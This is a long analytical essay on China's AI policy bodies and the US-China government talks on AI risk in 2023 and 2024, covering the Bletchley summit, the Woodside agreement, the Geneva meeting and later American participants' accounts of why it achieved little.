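# What the Chinese government understood about AI, and its talks with the United States in 2023 and 2024

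## Which Chinese bodies make AI policy, and what it means to call them sophisticated

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their officials held one formal meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and it achieved little. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). China had regulated generative AI, which produces text and images, since 2023 (MacCarthy and Schonander, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, 2026). It is odd for a government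 to regulate chatbots closely and show so little interest in the risk of losing control of them. Perhaps its officials did not share the American view of the danger, or understood it and bargained for advantage, or saw the talks as another attempt to hold China back. Choosing among these explanations requires identifying which Chinese bodies made AI policy and what it would mean to call their officials sophisticated.

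### The terms of the argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The term has no agreed definition, but the Los Angeles Times reports that every major American developer is racing to build AGI. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the newspaper that China concentrates instead on spreading AI through its economy. If that is right, Chinese officials could regard the dangers of AGI as a problem that America is creating.

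Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. One possible cause is misalignment, which the Mint commentary *China and America must get serious about AI risk* describes as a system pursuing aims its creators did not intend. Another is recursive self-improvement, in which developers use their best models to build the next generation. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that American companies have begun to do this and fear it could lead to AI that humans cannot control.

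Catastrophic risk is the wider term, since it also covers deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to help design a biological weapon. A government can take misuse very seriously and still doubt that AI will escape its operators' control. Many AI researchers also doubted this in 2024, so calling the danger theoretical did not show that an official knew nothing about it.

The Geneva talks were an official, or Track I, dialogue, in which serving representatives spoke for their governments. In an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue, scholars, former officials or company staff speak only for themselves. If serving officials also attend, it is called Track 1.5. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander credit it with helping to prepare for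 the Geneva talks. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has seven years' experience of Track II talks on the subject, discussed the two sides' shared worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Some Chinese security scholars had therefore been hearing American arguments about AI for years before the governments met, but it is unknown how much of this reached the officials in Geneva.

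### Party commissions and ministries

China has two chains of authority, the government and the Communist Party. Ministries belong to the State Council, the cabinet headed by the premier. The Party stands above the State Council, and its leaders direct particular fields through commissions. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, count ten such commissions, which Xi created over a decade to put the government under direct Party management and his own control. Ministers usually make up much of a commission's membership, and the State Council must follow the commission's decisions.

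A commission also has more power than a leading small group, an older type of body that mostly coordinates. A commission makes policy and can issue documents and regulations in its own name. Most coordinating bodies under the State Council cannot do that. Their member agencies must carry out each decision separately, according to NPC Observer (2023), a site that follows China's legislature.

The Party and state chains of authority join in the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It does the daily work of a Party commission on cyberspace and is also an agency of the State Council. It formally belongs to a class of State Council offices that only assist the premier, but as NPC Observer points out, it issues and enforces rules. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), a survey of the institutions as of that July, describes how the CAC grew from an online censor into a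 regulator of cybersecurity, data exports and privacy, with potential jurisdiction over almost everything that happens online. In 2021 the CAC blocked the app of the ride-hailing company DiDi, soon after the company listed its shares in New York.

The table combines the duties that Asia Society describes with the delegation list that the White House published after Geneva.

| Body | Position | Work that bore on AI in 2023 and 2024 | On the Geneva list |
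|---|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party commission | Sets national research strategy and chooses major projects | No, but its office, MOST, is |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Ministry, and office of that commission | Plans basic research, national laboratories and scientific cooperation with other countries | Yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Office of a Party commission, and state regulator | Leads the rule-making on chatbots, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms | Yes |
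| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Ministry | Runs industrial policy and industrial standards; oversees an influential telecoms and digital-economy think tank | Yes |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Ministry-level planning body of the State Council, despite its name | Draws up economic plans, including those for high-tech industry; manages the new National Data Administration | Yes |
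| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Ministry | Conducts diplomacy | Yes |
| Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Party office | Serves the Party's commission on foreign policy | Yes |
| TC260 | Standards committee | Writes technical standards for cybersecurity, including tests for AI rules | No |

None of the bodies on this list was in charge of AI as a whole, and Asia Society does not include preventing loss of control among the duties of any of them. The body that comes closest to having that duty is a national committee on the ethics of science and technology, which Asia Society calls enigmatic. The Japan Times (2024) reported that each side had roughly nine officials in Geneva, which averages one or two for each of the six Chinese bodies.

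### The reorganisation of March 2023

MOST had once been the obvious ministry for a foreign government to approach about advanced AI. Using information up to the end of 2020, Uber found in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, that two ministries led the government's AI plans. MOST coordinated strategy and academic research, and MIIT coordinated the testing and fielding of applications. But Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua, told Caixin Global (2023) that national research tasks were scattered among many ministries and similar bodies, each with its own plans and projects.

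In March 2023 the Party and the State Council placed the Central Science and Technology Commission above these bodies. Under the founding plan, which CSET translated as *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), the commission deliberates on national strategy, decides on major research projects and coordinates military with civilian science. It absorbed three State Council leading groups and a Party group on national laboratories, and took over leadership of the ethics committee. According to Qian's *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (2023), the commission reports directly to the Politburo and has jurisdiction over MOST.

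MOST gave up much of its operational work in exchange for its place in this system. Its officials stopped reviewing and managing individual research projects, as China Daily (2023) reported, and were instead to supervise the institutions that did so. Chinese commentators called this separating the athletes from the referees. The 2018 reorganisation had the same aim, and Naughton and colleagues infer from its reappearance that the first attempt failed. MOST also transferred other functions, along with their budgets. MIIT took over high-tech industrial development and its zones, the National Development and Reform Commission took over planning how technology should serve economic growth, and the labour ministry took over recruiting foreign experts.

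In return, the whole ministry became the commission's working office and kept the planning of strategy, basic research and the national laboratories. Observers disagree about whether this strengthened the ministry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as weakened in the introduction to its translation, and The Diplomat (2023) said MOST had been relegated to administrative duties. Asia Society and Naughton and colleagues expected it to gain influence. Part of the disagreement is over what to count, since a ministry can lose money and staff and still move closer to the people who make decisions. Later evidence favours the second view. By December 2024, according to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), the commission had used MOST to make MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering adopt its guidelines for centrally funded research. But this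 evidence concerns research funding, and most of it may postdate the Geneva talks. It does not show whether anyone consulted the commission about AI safety.

When State Councillor Xiao Jie presented the plan to legislators, he explained the change by citing international competition and "external containment and suppression", according to Xinhua's *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023). Naughton and colleagues place the commission in a series of top-level bodies that Chinese leaders created after external shocks: the split with the Soviet Union, the sanctions that followed the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Formal work on the redesign had been under way since 2018, so the chip controls of October 2022 cannot have started it, but by 2023 the commission was to direct China's response to American sanctions.

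MOST thus came to Geneva as the office of a body whose job was to overcome the kind of restrictions the United States was imposing. A delegation that included MOST would probably raise export controls whether its members thought the risk of losing control of AI was absurd, thought it was real but useful as a bargaining counter, or suspected a trap. The change of subject in Geneva is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

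The commission was also new. State media reported its first meeting on 21 August 2023, less than three months before Woodside. Its leadership was unclear that summer, when Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to chair it and Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and Xi's former chief of staff, to be his deputy. MacroPolo later identified Ding as its director.

### Four things that "sophisticated" can mean

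Technical knowledge is an understanding of how AI models work, such as how training can produce behaviour that the developers never specified, or why a model that passes a safety test may still fail in use. Officials may have this knowledge themselves or get it from advisers, so the evidence for it is in the officials' careers and in who briefs them.

Regulatory skill is the ability to write rules that companies can follow and inspectors can enforce. Evidence of it comes from the rules, the technical standards that support them and the record of enforcement.

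Judging catastrophic risk means deciding how likely the worst outcomes are, how soon they might come and what is worth giving up to avoid them. This draws on technical knowledge, but two equally well-informed people can disagree widely. A Chinese estimate that differs from the American one therefore does not by itself show ignorance.

Skill in negotiation means knowing what the other side wants, how much it values one's agreement, and what to hold back. This skill makes other kinds of sophistication harder to measure, because a capable negotiator may find it useful to appear less informed or less worried than he is. Daniel Remler, an American official who took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted Chinese claims of ignorance about the risks of AGI.

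The CAC shows how an agency can have one kind of sophistication without another. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 column in The Korea Times, notes that China's earlier AI regulation emphasised political controls. To keep a chatbot from producing forbidden political content, a regulator must define the offence, make a company answerable for it and devise a test. This takes regulatory skill, but an agency could do it well for years without forming an opinion on whether a future system might resist its operators.

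The same caution applies to a government's delegates abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. This account may be a little oversimplified, since the White House list includes MOST, MIIT and the CAC. But the list doesn't name the Chinese delegates, and the technical ministries could have sent international staff rather than technical experts. If Carnegie is right, the choice of delegates is much better evidence of how Beijing understood the meeting than of what people there knew about AI.

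### The evidence and its limits

No transcript of the Geneva meeting is public. The White House readout, the US government's own summary, is a few paragraphs long. It describes a "candid and constructive discussion" in which the two sides exchanged perspectives, and it lists points the Americans made, including a complaint about China's misuse of AI. It attributes no position to the Chinese delegation. Reporting from the time adds little. The Japan Times reported that the two sides talked for seven hours in a hotel and shared a wish to prevent a computer-triggered nuclear war.

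Most first-hand accounts come from Americans, and the fullest of them date from 2026. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in an interview carried by WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), that the Chinese were professional and courteous but "chose not to take the AI risk seriously". His account carries weight because he was in the room, but he gave it more than two years later, in the week of another summit and shortly after publishing an article that warned against expecting much from China. He can testify to what he heard, but his claim that the Chinese side "chose" its attitude is an inference about motive. The four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times are anonymous, and the newspaper does not give their nationality. They describe high hopes abruptly dashed, a much more negative account than the reports of May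 2024. The difference could arise because readouts are polite by convention, or because people remember a meeting differently once they know that nothing came of it.

Accounts from people further removed from the talks are weaker evidence. In September 2026 an unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that a public warning about AI by China's spy chief matched private thinking inside Xi's government. This is an American's report of Chinese opinion in 2026. It cannot be assumed to hold for 2024, because Center thinks Chinese researchers have come to take the risks more seriously since the talks. Accounts even differ on the subject of the Geneva meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as focused on military applications, whereas the White House announced a discussion of AI risk and safety.

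The Chinese sources are official statements, laws, technical standards, organisation plans, the published careers of officials, and commentary from outlets close to the state. One such outlet, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise, according to The Korea Times. These sources contain what the authorities were willing to publish, which rarely includes private doubts. But the 2023 rules and the reorganisation plan have an advantage over the memories of the people who went to Geneva, because they were finished before anyone had a reason to explain why the talks failed.

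## The official talks of 2023 and 2024

Two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, the American and Chinese governments signed the same statement on the dangers of frontier AI at a summit in England. The summit's host had to defend his decision to invite China.

### The Bletchley Park summit

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited China, and some of the loudest objections came from his own Conservative Party, as Forrest and Devlin reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023). Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and that nobody sensible would expect it to honour a summit agreement. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's attitude to China "smells of appeasement".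 But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pressed for a tougher line on Beijing, called the invitation broadly good news. He accepted that China might learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude China before talks had begun.

In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak defended inviting China by arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. Chinese officials could attend only the first day of the summit, as Britain reserved the second for countries it considered like-minded. Although China had accepted the invitation, Sunak still could not promise a week before the summit that its officials would come.

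China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), to the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. China Daily reported that Wu said at the opening session that China was willing to communicate more about the safe use of AI and to help build an international framework for governing it. According to the commentary *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), he called more specifically for cooperation against unintended harms from frontier models.

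At Bletchley, Wu also presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced the month before. Its lead author was the CAC, not Wu's ministry, according to *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). Matt Sheehan, who wrote the paper's passage on AI, thought Beijing had sent mixed messages about which of the two agencies would lead its international work on AI.

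On the first day of the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They attributed the particular dangers of frontier AI to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

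The declaration's commitments are much weaker than its description of the risks. The signatories resolved to identify risks of shared concern and study them together, to build risk-based policies at home, to support an international network of safety researchers, and to meet again in 2024. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities. But no signatory has to test a model, disclose anything or withhold a model from release. Each may classify risks according to its "national circumstances" and cooperate "as appropriate". Truss's worry about Chinese compliance was largely irrelevant, because the declaration contains almost no commitments that a government could break.

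For the same reason, the Chinese signature is poor evidence of what Beijing believed. A government could sign to secure a place at later meetings, or because the text also deals at length with privacy, fairness and the needs of developing countries. The signature is better evidence of what Beijing knew. Six months before the Geneva talks, a vice-minister from one of the ministries that would take part attended a summit about loss of control, and his government endorsed a sentence describing it. If Chinese delegates in Geneva treated the danger as academic, they did so after it had already been raised with their government.

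According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants agreed that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were particularly pressing. The summary does not attribute that view to particular countries, so it adds little about China. It does record that all the countries present welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead with an advisory panel from the participating countries.

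The second day produced a more practical agreement, which did not include China. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the risks they had in mind, including national security, and envisages cooperation between governments with "aligned interests". None of the ten companies was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent had been on the summit's guest list.

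Wu was still at Bletchley that day. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), Britain left him out of the official photograph and did not announce his presence, which MOST disclosed only on 3 November. The ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing plan. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries. Reuters also mentioned protocol, since Wu was junior to the others there.

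China's absence from the testing plan does not clearly show that it refused to join. Eighteen of the 28 countries behind the declaration, including China, are missing from the plan, and Wu may not have been in the room when the others agreed to it. Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin had described two sets of meetings for the second day, a small group under Sunak and ministerial sessions under his science secretary. Wu may have attended only the ministerial sessions. Sunak was satisfied with the result. He told reporters that some had said Britain should not invite China and others that it would never get an agreement with the Chinese, and that "both were wrong".

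### Woodside and the winter that followed

Biden and Xi agreed to much less at their meeting on 15 November 2023 than some had expected. Days earlier, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had cited unnamed sources who said the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads (Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*). American specialists doubted it, and Matt Murray, a senior US diplomat, did not expect any agreement on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). The same article reported that Bonnie Jenkins, a State Department official, explained in the week of the summit why Washington had removed a promise of human control over nuclear weapons from its own declaration on military AI: the promise might have kept other states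 from endorsing the text.

Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, was more accurate. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* (2023), published the day before the summit, he said he would be shocked by a pledge but had heard that the two sides might set up a working group on AI. He added that the Chinese also wanted to use the group to complain about technology controls. Bishop did not name his source, and Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* cited him for the same claim, so it is not independent confirmation. But he was writing six months before the Geneva talks, so he was not trying to explain their failure after the fact. If he was right, the Chinese had planned from the beginning to protest the controls, and their protest in Geneva cannot have been only a reaction to what the Americans said there.

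The two governments agreed to hold talks, but neither announced a pledge on weapons. They described the talks differently from the start. The American version is a single sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), which reports that the two leaders agreed their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI and ways to "improve AI safety".

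The Chinese version has more about AI and nothing about its dangers. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI with climate change as an emerging field in which the two countries have common interests, and again among subjects for cooperation that include counternarcotics and science. The ministry reports that Biden was ready to strengthen cooperation in AI. It records an agreement on "China-U.S. government talks on AI" but does not use the words "risk" or "safety" to describe them. In the same readout, Xi complains that American export controls and sanctions are meant to contain China and deprive its people of their right to development.

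Foreign Minister Wang Yi described the results to the press the same day. In *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he put the AI talks under global governance, beside climate change, and put military contacts and the working group on drugs under a separate heading for security. At least in public, then, Beijing had agreed to talks about AI in general, whereas the White House had agreed to talks about its dangers. A Chinese official could have spent the Geneva meeting on development, the United Nations and American restrictions and still kept to the terms his government had published.

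A second difference concerns who should attend the talks. At his press conference Biden promised to "get our experts together" to discuss risk and safety, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). Neither readout of the summit includes that promise, and both refer only to government talks, which diplomats can conduct. By May the White House was saying that both leaders had affirmed at Woodside the need to convene government experts. Americans were later disappointed that China sent so few technical people, partly because they expected experts to attend. The published Chinese texts show no sign that Beijing had accepted that expectation.

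The two governments had a separate channel for export controls. The American readout lists export control enforcement among the subjects for continuing consultations between officials, and Wang's list also includes export control. The Chinese could therefore complain about chips there, but they chose to do so in the AI talks as well, either to bargain or because the restrictions mattered more to them than anything else about AI.

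The day after the summit, Sheehan said that the Chinese readout was vaguer than the American one and that neither side had explained what form the talks would take. He advised Washington to learn what the CAC and MOST each wanted and could do, and to exchange working methods before trying for binding agreements. He reasoned that domestic rules would shape how companies built their models more than any treaty would.

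Preparing the talks took six months. In late January 2024 Wang met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in Bangkok for 12 hours over two days, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). Afterwards the Chinese announced that an "intergovernmental dialogue mechanism" on AI would first meet that spring, CGTN's *China, U.S. agree to boost cooperation in anti-drug, AI* (2024) reported. The word "mechanism" suggests a standing arrangement with further meetings. An American official also described progress towards a dialogue in the spring, according to Magnier's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*, but AI had to share the agenda with Taiwan, Ukraine, the Red Sea and Korea.

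Biden and Xi discussed AI again by telephone on 2 April, along with drugs, military communications and climate, according to NY1 (2024). The announcements from these months gave a season for the AI talks but no agenda. The two countries acted faster on other promises from Woodside. Their top generals spoke in December, and defence officials met in January. In Bangkok the two sides agreed to launch a joint working group on drugs, whereas for AI they had only a first meeting planned.

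### Geneva: the delegations and the agenda

On 13 May 2024 the White House announced that the two sides would meet the next day to discuss how each understood the risks of advanced AI and tried to deal with them. A senior American official, speaking anonymously, gave reporters more detail, which Radio Free Asia reported in *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The official said the talks would cover only risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems. They would not aim at "any particular deliverables", but the results would influence later rounds. Asked whether the two sides might promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, the official declined to comment and repeated that no major agreement was likely. The official saw the Cold War as a precedent, because Washington had talked to Moscow about preventing nuclear war while competing with it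 in other areas.

The same official said that China was deploying AI quickly in civilian, military and security work, often in ways that harmed the security of the United States and its allies. Washington had taken "targeted actions" in response and would raise its concerns again in Geneva, where each side could communicate its "respective areas of concern". The American plan therefore combined a technical exchange about shared dangers with complaints about China's conduct, and the Chinese were likely to bring complaints of their own.

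Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department officials accompanied them. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, as Zhuang, Han and Sim reported in *China-US artificial intelligence talks ‘deep, professional and constructive’*. Officials from MOST, the CAC and the three other bodies on the White House list accompanied him.

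Both American leaders had technology in their job titles, while Yang's job was relations with the United States and its neighbours. Sheehan had treated the CAC and MOST as the likely rivals for the lead, but both attended under Yang, a diplomat. This spared Beijing from choosing between the two agencies. It also put in charge an official responsible for the whole relationship with Washington, in which AI was one of many disputes. The choice fits Carnegie's later account of a delegation of foreign-policy experts.

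Neither government listed its defence ministry among its participants. This counts against MacCarthy and Schonander's description of the meeting as focused on military applications, even though the Americans meant to raise China's military use of AI. The officials who attended could have exchanged warnings about weapons, but they were not the right people to agree limits on them.

The US Department of Commerce, which administers the controls on advanced chips, attended the Geneva talks. Neither government's list of participants included China's commerce ministry, the usual counterpart on trade restrictions. Beijing would probably have sent someone from that ministry if it had meant to negotiate seriously over the chip rules. The delegation it sent seems better suited to protesting the rules than to negotiating a deal, although a protest can also be a first step in negotiations.

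### Geneva: the two readouts

Each government published its own summary on 15 May. The American one came from Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson. The Chinese one appeared on a social media account of Yang's department, and the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced it with an English translation. The table sets the two side by side.

| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry, from Geopolitechs |
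|---|---|---|
| Description of the event | A meeting on AI risk and safety | The "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Leaders | Chhabra and Center; no Chinese official by name | Yang, Center and Chhabra, as joint chairs |
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | Risks of the technology, global governance, and other issues of concern to each side |
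| What AI is for | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries, which requires safe, secure and trustworthy systems | Economic and social development, with AI that puts people first and is beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | More work towards a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The UN as the main channel, leading to widely accepted standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions on China and suppression of it in AI |
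| Views attributed to both sides | None on the substance | AI brings both opportunities and risks; both sides will carry out what their leaders agreed in San Francisco |
| Next steps | Lines of communication on AI risk should stay open; no date | China is willing to communicate more with other countries, including the United States; no date |

Each government published its own complaint, the Americans' about misuse of AI and China's about restrictions, and left out the other's. AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* noted that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. The briefing before the meeting points to military and security uses. AP's background on China's surveillance system and on American fears of AI disinformation suggests other possibilities, but AP did not report that the delegates discussed either.

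Geopolitechs translates the last subject in the Chinese text as "other issues of mutual concern", but the Chinese words, *gezi guanqie*, are closer to "of concern to each side respectively". That is nearly what the American official had told reporters before the meeting. Both governments therefore expected each side to raise its own concerns, which makes it harder to portray the Chinese protest as a breach of an agreed agenda. The Americans could still object that they had limited the talks to risk and safety, which excluded chip controls, though Beijing's published account of Woodside contains no such limit.

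Only Beijing claimed any common ground on substance. According to its readout, both sides presented their views on the risks of AI and what they were doing about them, and both recognised that the technology was dangerous as well as promising. Some of those present, however, remember the Chinese dismissing the danger. Both accounts can be true, because the readout claims very little. It refers to AI technology in general, never to advanced or frontier systems, and even an official who had only fraud and political disinformation in mind could agree that AI carries risks.

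The White House did not attribute any views to the Chinese, perhaps because governments often avoid speaking for each other, or because the Chinese had said little that the Americans wanted to repeat.

Neither readout mentions loss of control, biological weapons or nuclear weapons. Both are much less specific than the text the two governments had endorsed six months earlier, which described misuse and failures of control and called the possible harm catastrophic. The readouts are short summaries that leave out most of a seven-hour meeting, so the delegates may still have discussed these subjects. The documents of May 2024 therefore can neither confirm nor refute the later accounts of how the Chinese side responded to American warnings about runaway AI.

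The tone of news reports on the meeting depended on which text they put first. AP led with the two complaints, while Zhuang and colleagues, in the South China Morning Post, led with the Chinese description of a deep and professional exchange. Geopolitechs was blunter than either and described the result as very limited consensus with no agreement.

### The second round that did not take place

Before and after Geneva, both governments implied that there would be more meetings. The American official had spoken of future rounds, and Beijing called this one the first. But neither readout included a date for the next session, a list of subjects to pursue or a group of officials to prepare it. Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, but no second round had taken place by the time Biden and Xi met again in November.

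The two governments set up the talks in a way that made it easy to let them lapse. The talks had no deliverables, so the delegations had no unfinished text to return to, and the working group that Bishop had heard about never became part of the announced arrangement. Each side had also put on record a complaint that the other could not settle in this forum. Yang's delegation could not promise to change how China's army and security services used AI, and Washington regarded its restrictions as a response to that use. The American presidential election in November also left little time. These explanations are inferred from the design of the talks and the calendar, and they do not show which government was less willing to meet again.

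The next public result on AI came in November 2024, when the two countries' leaders agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this the first such statement by the two countries, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The American official had declined to comment on this subject on the eve of the Geneva talks.

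## How American participants explain what happened in Geneva

By 2026 Donald Trump had succeeded Biden, and his government and Xi's were considering new talks on AI. The Americans who looked back on the Geneva talks at that time largely agree on what happened there but disagree about why.

### What the accounts have in common

The four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic subject and quickly turned to export controls. Nobody disputes that the delegation turned to export controls, and China's own summary confirms it.

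The first half depends on memory. The Japan Times reported that month that the two sides shared some fears. Jake Sullivan also recalled common ground in an article for Mint, writing that Geneva produced no significant results but that both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, which he did not name. If he is right, the Chinese cannot have dismissed everything the Americans raised. They may have engaged on dangers such as accidental nuclear war but dismissed loss of control, which would also fit the four attendees' memories.

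It is harder to know how far the meeting fell short of expectations. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the official who briefed reporters beforehand had promised nothing. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (Harjani 2024), published a week after the meeting, described it as a meeting of mid-level officials that had not aimed at any substantive outcome. Both descriptions may be accurate, since governments often lower expectations in public while hoping for more in private. The Americans may also remember their hopes as higher than they were. Seth Center of the State Department describes the meeting's purpose in modest terms, as "to try and frame an agenda".

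### A play for advantage

In the September 2026 interview carried by WVIA, Center said the two presidents had told their officials to discuss AI safety and possible cooperation on the risks. He said the Americans took this mandate seriously, but "the Chinese side decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He called their conduct China's standard diplomatic playbook. He had recently written in the New York Times that, if the past was any guide, China would have little interest in anything beyond a competitive advantage.

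Events of the previous six months give this some support. China had endorsed the Bletchley text and had a separate channel for discussing export controls, and Bishop reported before Woodside that China meant to complain about the controls in the AI talks as well.

Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the most developed argument for the same view. McGuire led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council, though he does not say that he went to Geneva. He argues that Beijing fears falling further behind the United States in AI much more than it fears what a terrorist might do with a dangerous model, and so treats safety talks as a chance to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. If the Chinese government believes this, it has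 reason to bring up the controls whenever it meets American officials.

*MAD problem*, an unsigned article reposted online, makes the stronger charge that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its controls on advanced chips, citing people familiar with the talks. It adds that American diplomats see a habit of manipulating dialogue, and gives the example of China ending climate discussions in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Setting such a condition on safety talks would clearly be bargaining, but the claim is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's memory that both sides identified areas of risk, or with the Chinese summary, which says that both sides presented their views on the subject. Center, Sullivan and Daniel Remler do not describe any such ultimatum in their interviews.

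Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. Singer, a Carnegie scholar who convenes unofficial dialogues, was not a participant, and he does not say who proposed the deal or whether it came up in Geneva. If a Chinese official did propose it, that would be the best available evidence for Center's explanation. It would show that the Chinese knew what the Americans wanted and had decided what to ask for in return, which they could have done without knowing much about AI.

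When Center says the Chinese "chose" not to take the risk seriously, he seems to mean that officials chose not to discuss it or not to let it affect their actions, rather than that they found it improbable. He also said it was hard to imagine China subordinating its geopolitical ambitions to concerns about AI risk. Officials could have set those priorities while fully understanding the risk. Yet Center thinks that a body of Chinese researchers now takes the danger more seriously than before. If so, fewer of them did in 2024, and some of the indifference he met in Geneva may have been sincere.

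Both men use Geneva to support a policy. Center advises American negotiators to expect little, verify whatever China agrees to, and make sure the United States leads in every part of AI. McGuire wants "maximum pressure", meaning much tighter chip controls, because he thinks only a large and growing American lead will make Beijing negotiate in good faith. His case is stronger if the Chinese acted from calculation in 2024 than if they were merely unconvinced of the danger, because in that case they might have responded to better evidence rather than to more pressure.

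Center and McGuire also leave out the American complaint about China's misuse of AI. A Chinese delegate who heard that complaint could reasonably conclude that both sides had come partly to protest.

### Doubts about Chinese ignorance

Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, also went to Geneva. He told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted the Chinese were uninterested in AGI, as they claimed, or ignorant of its risks. He also said that China had not deliberately fallen behind in the race.

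His evidence comes from Chinese technologists. They follow American AI closely, and "sometimes they say what they think". He said many of them were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public because it could find flaws in software. The heads of leading Chinese laboratories had already complained that they were short of computing power, and some had said they might never catch up. Their despair presumably means that they want to reach the frontier. On this view, China says it prefers practical applications partly to present a weakness as a strategy.

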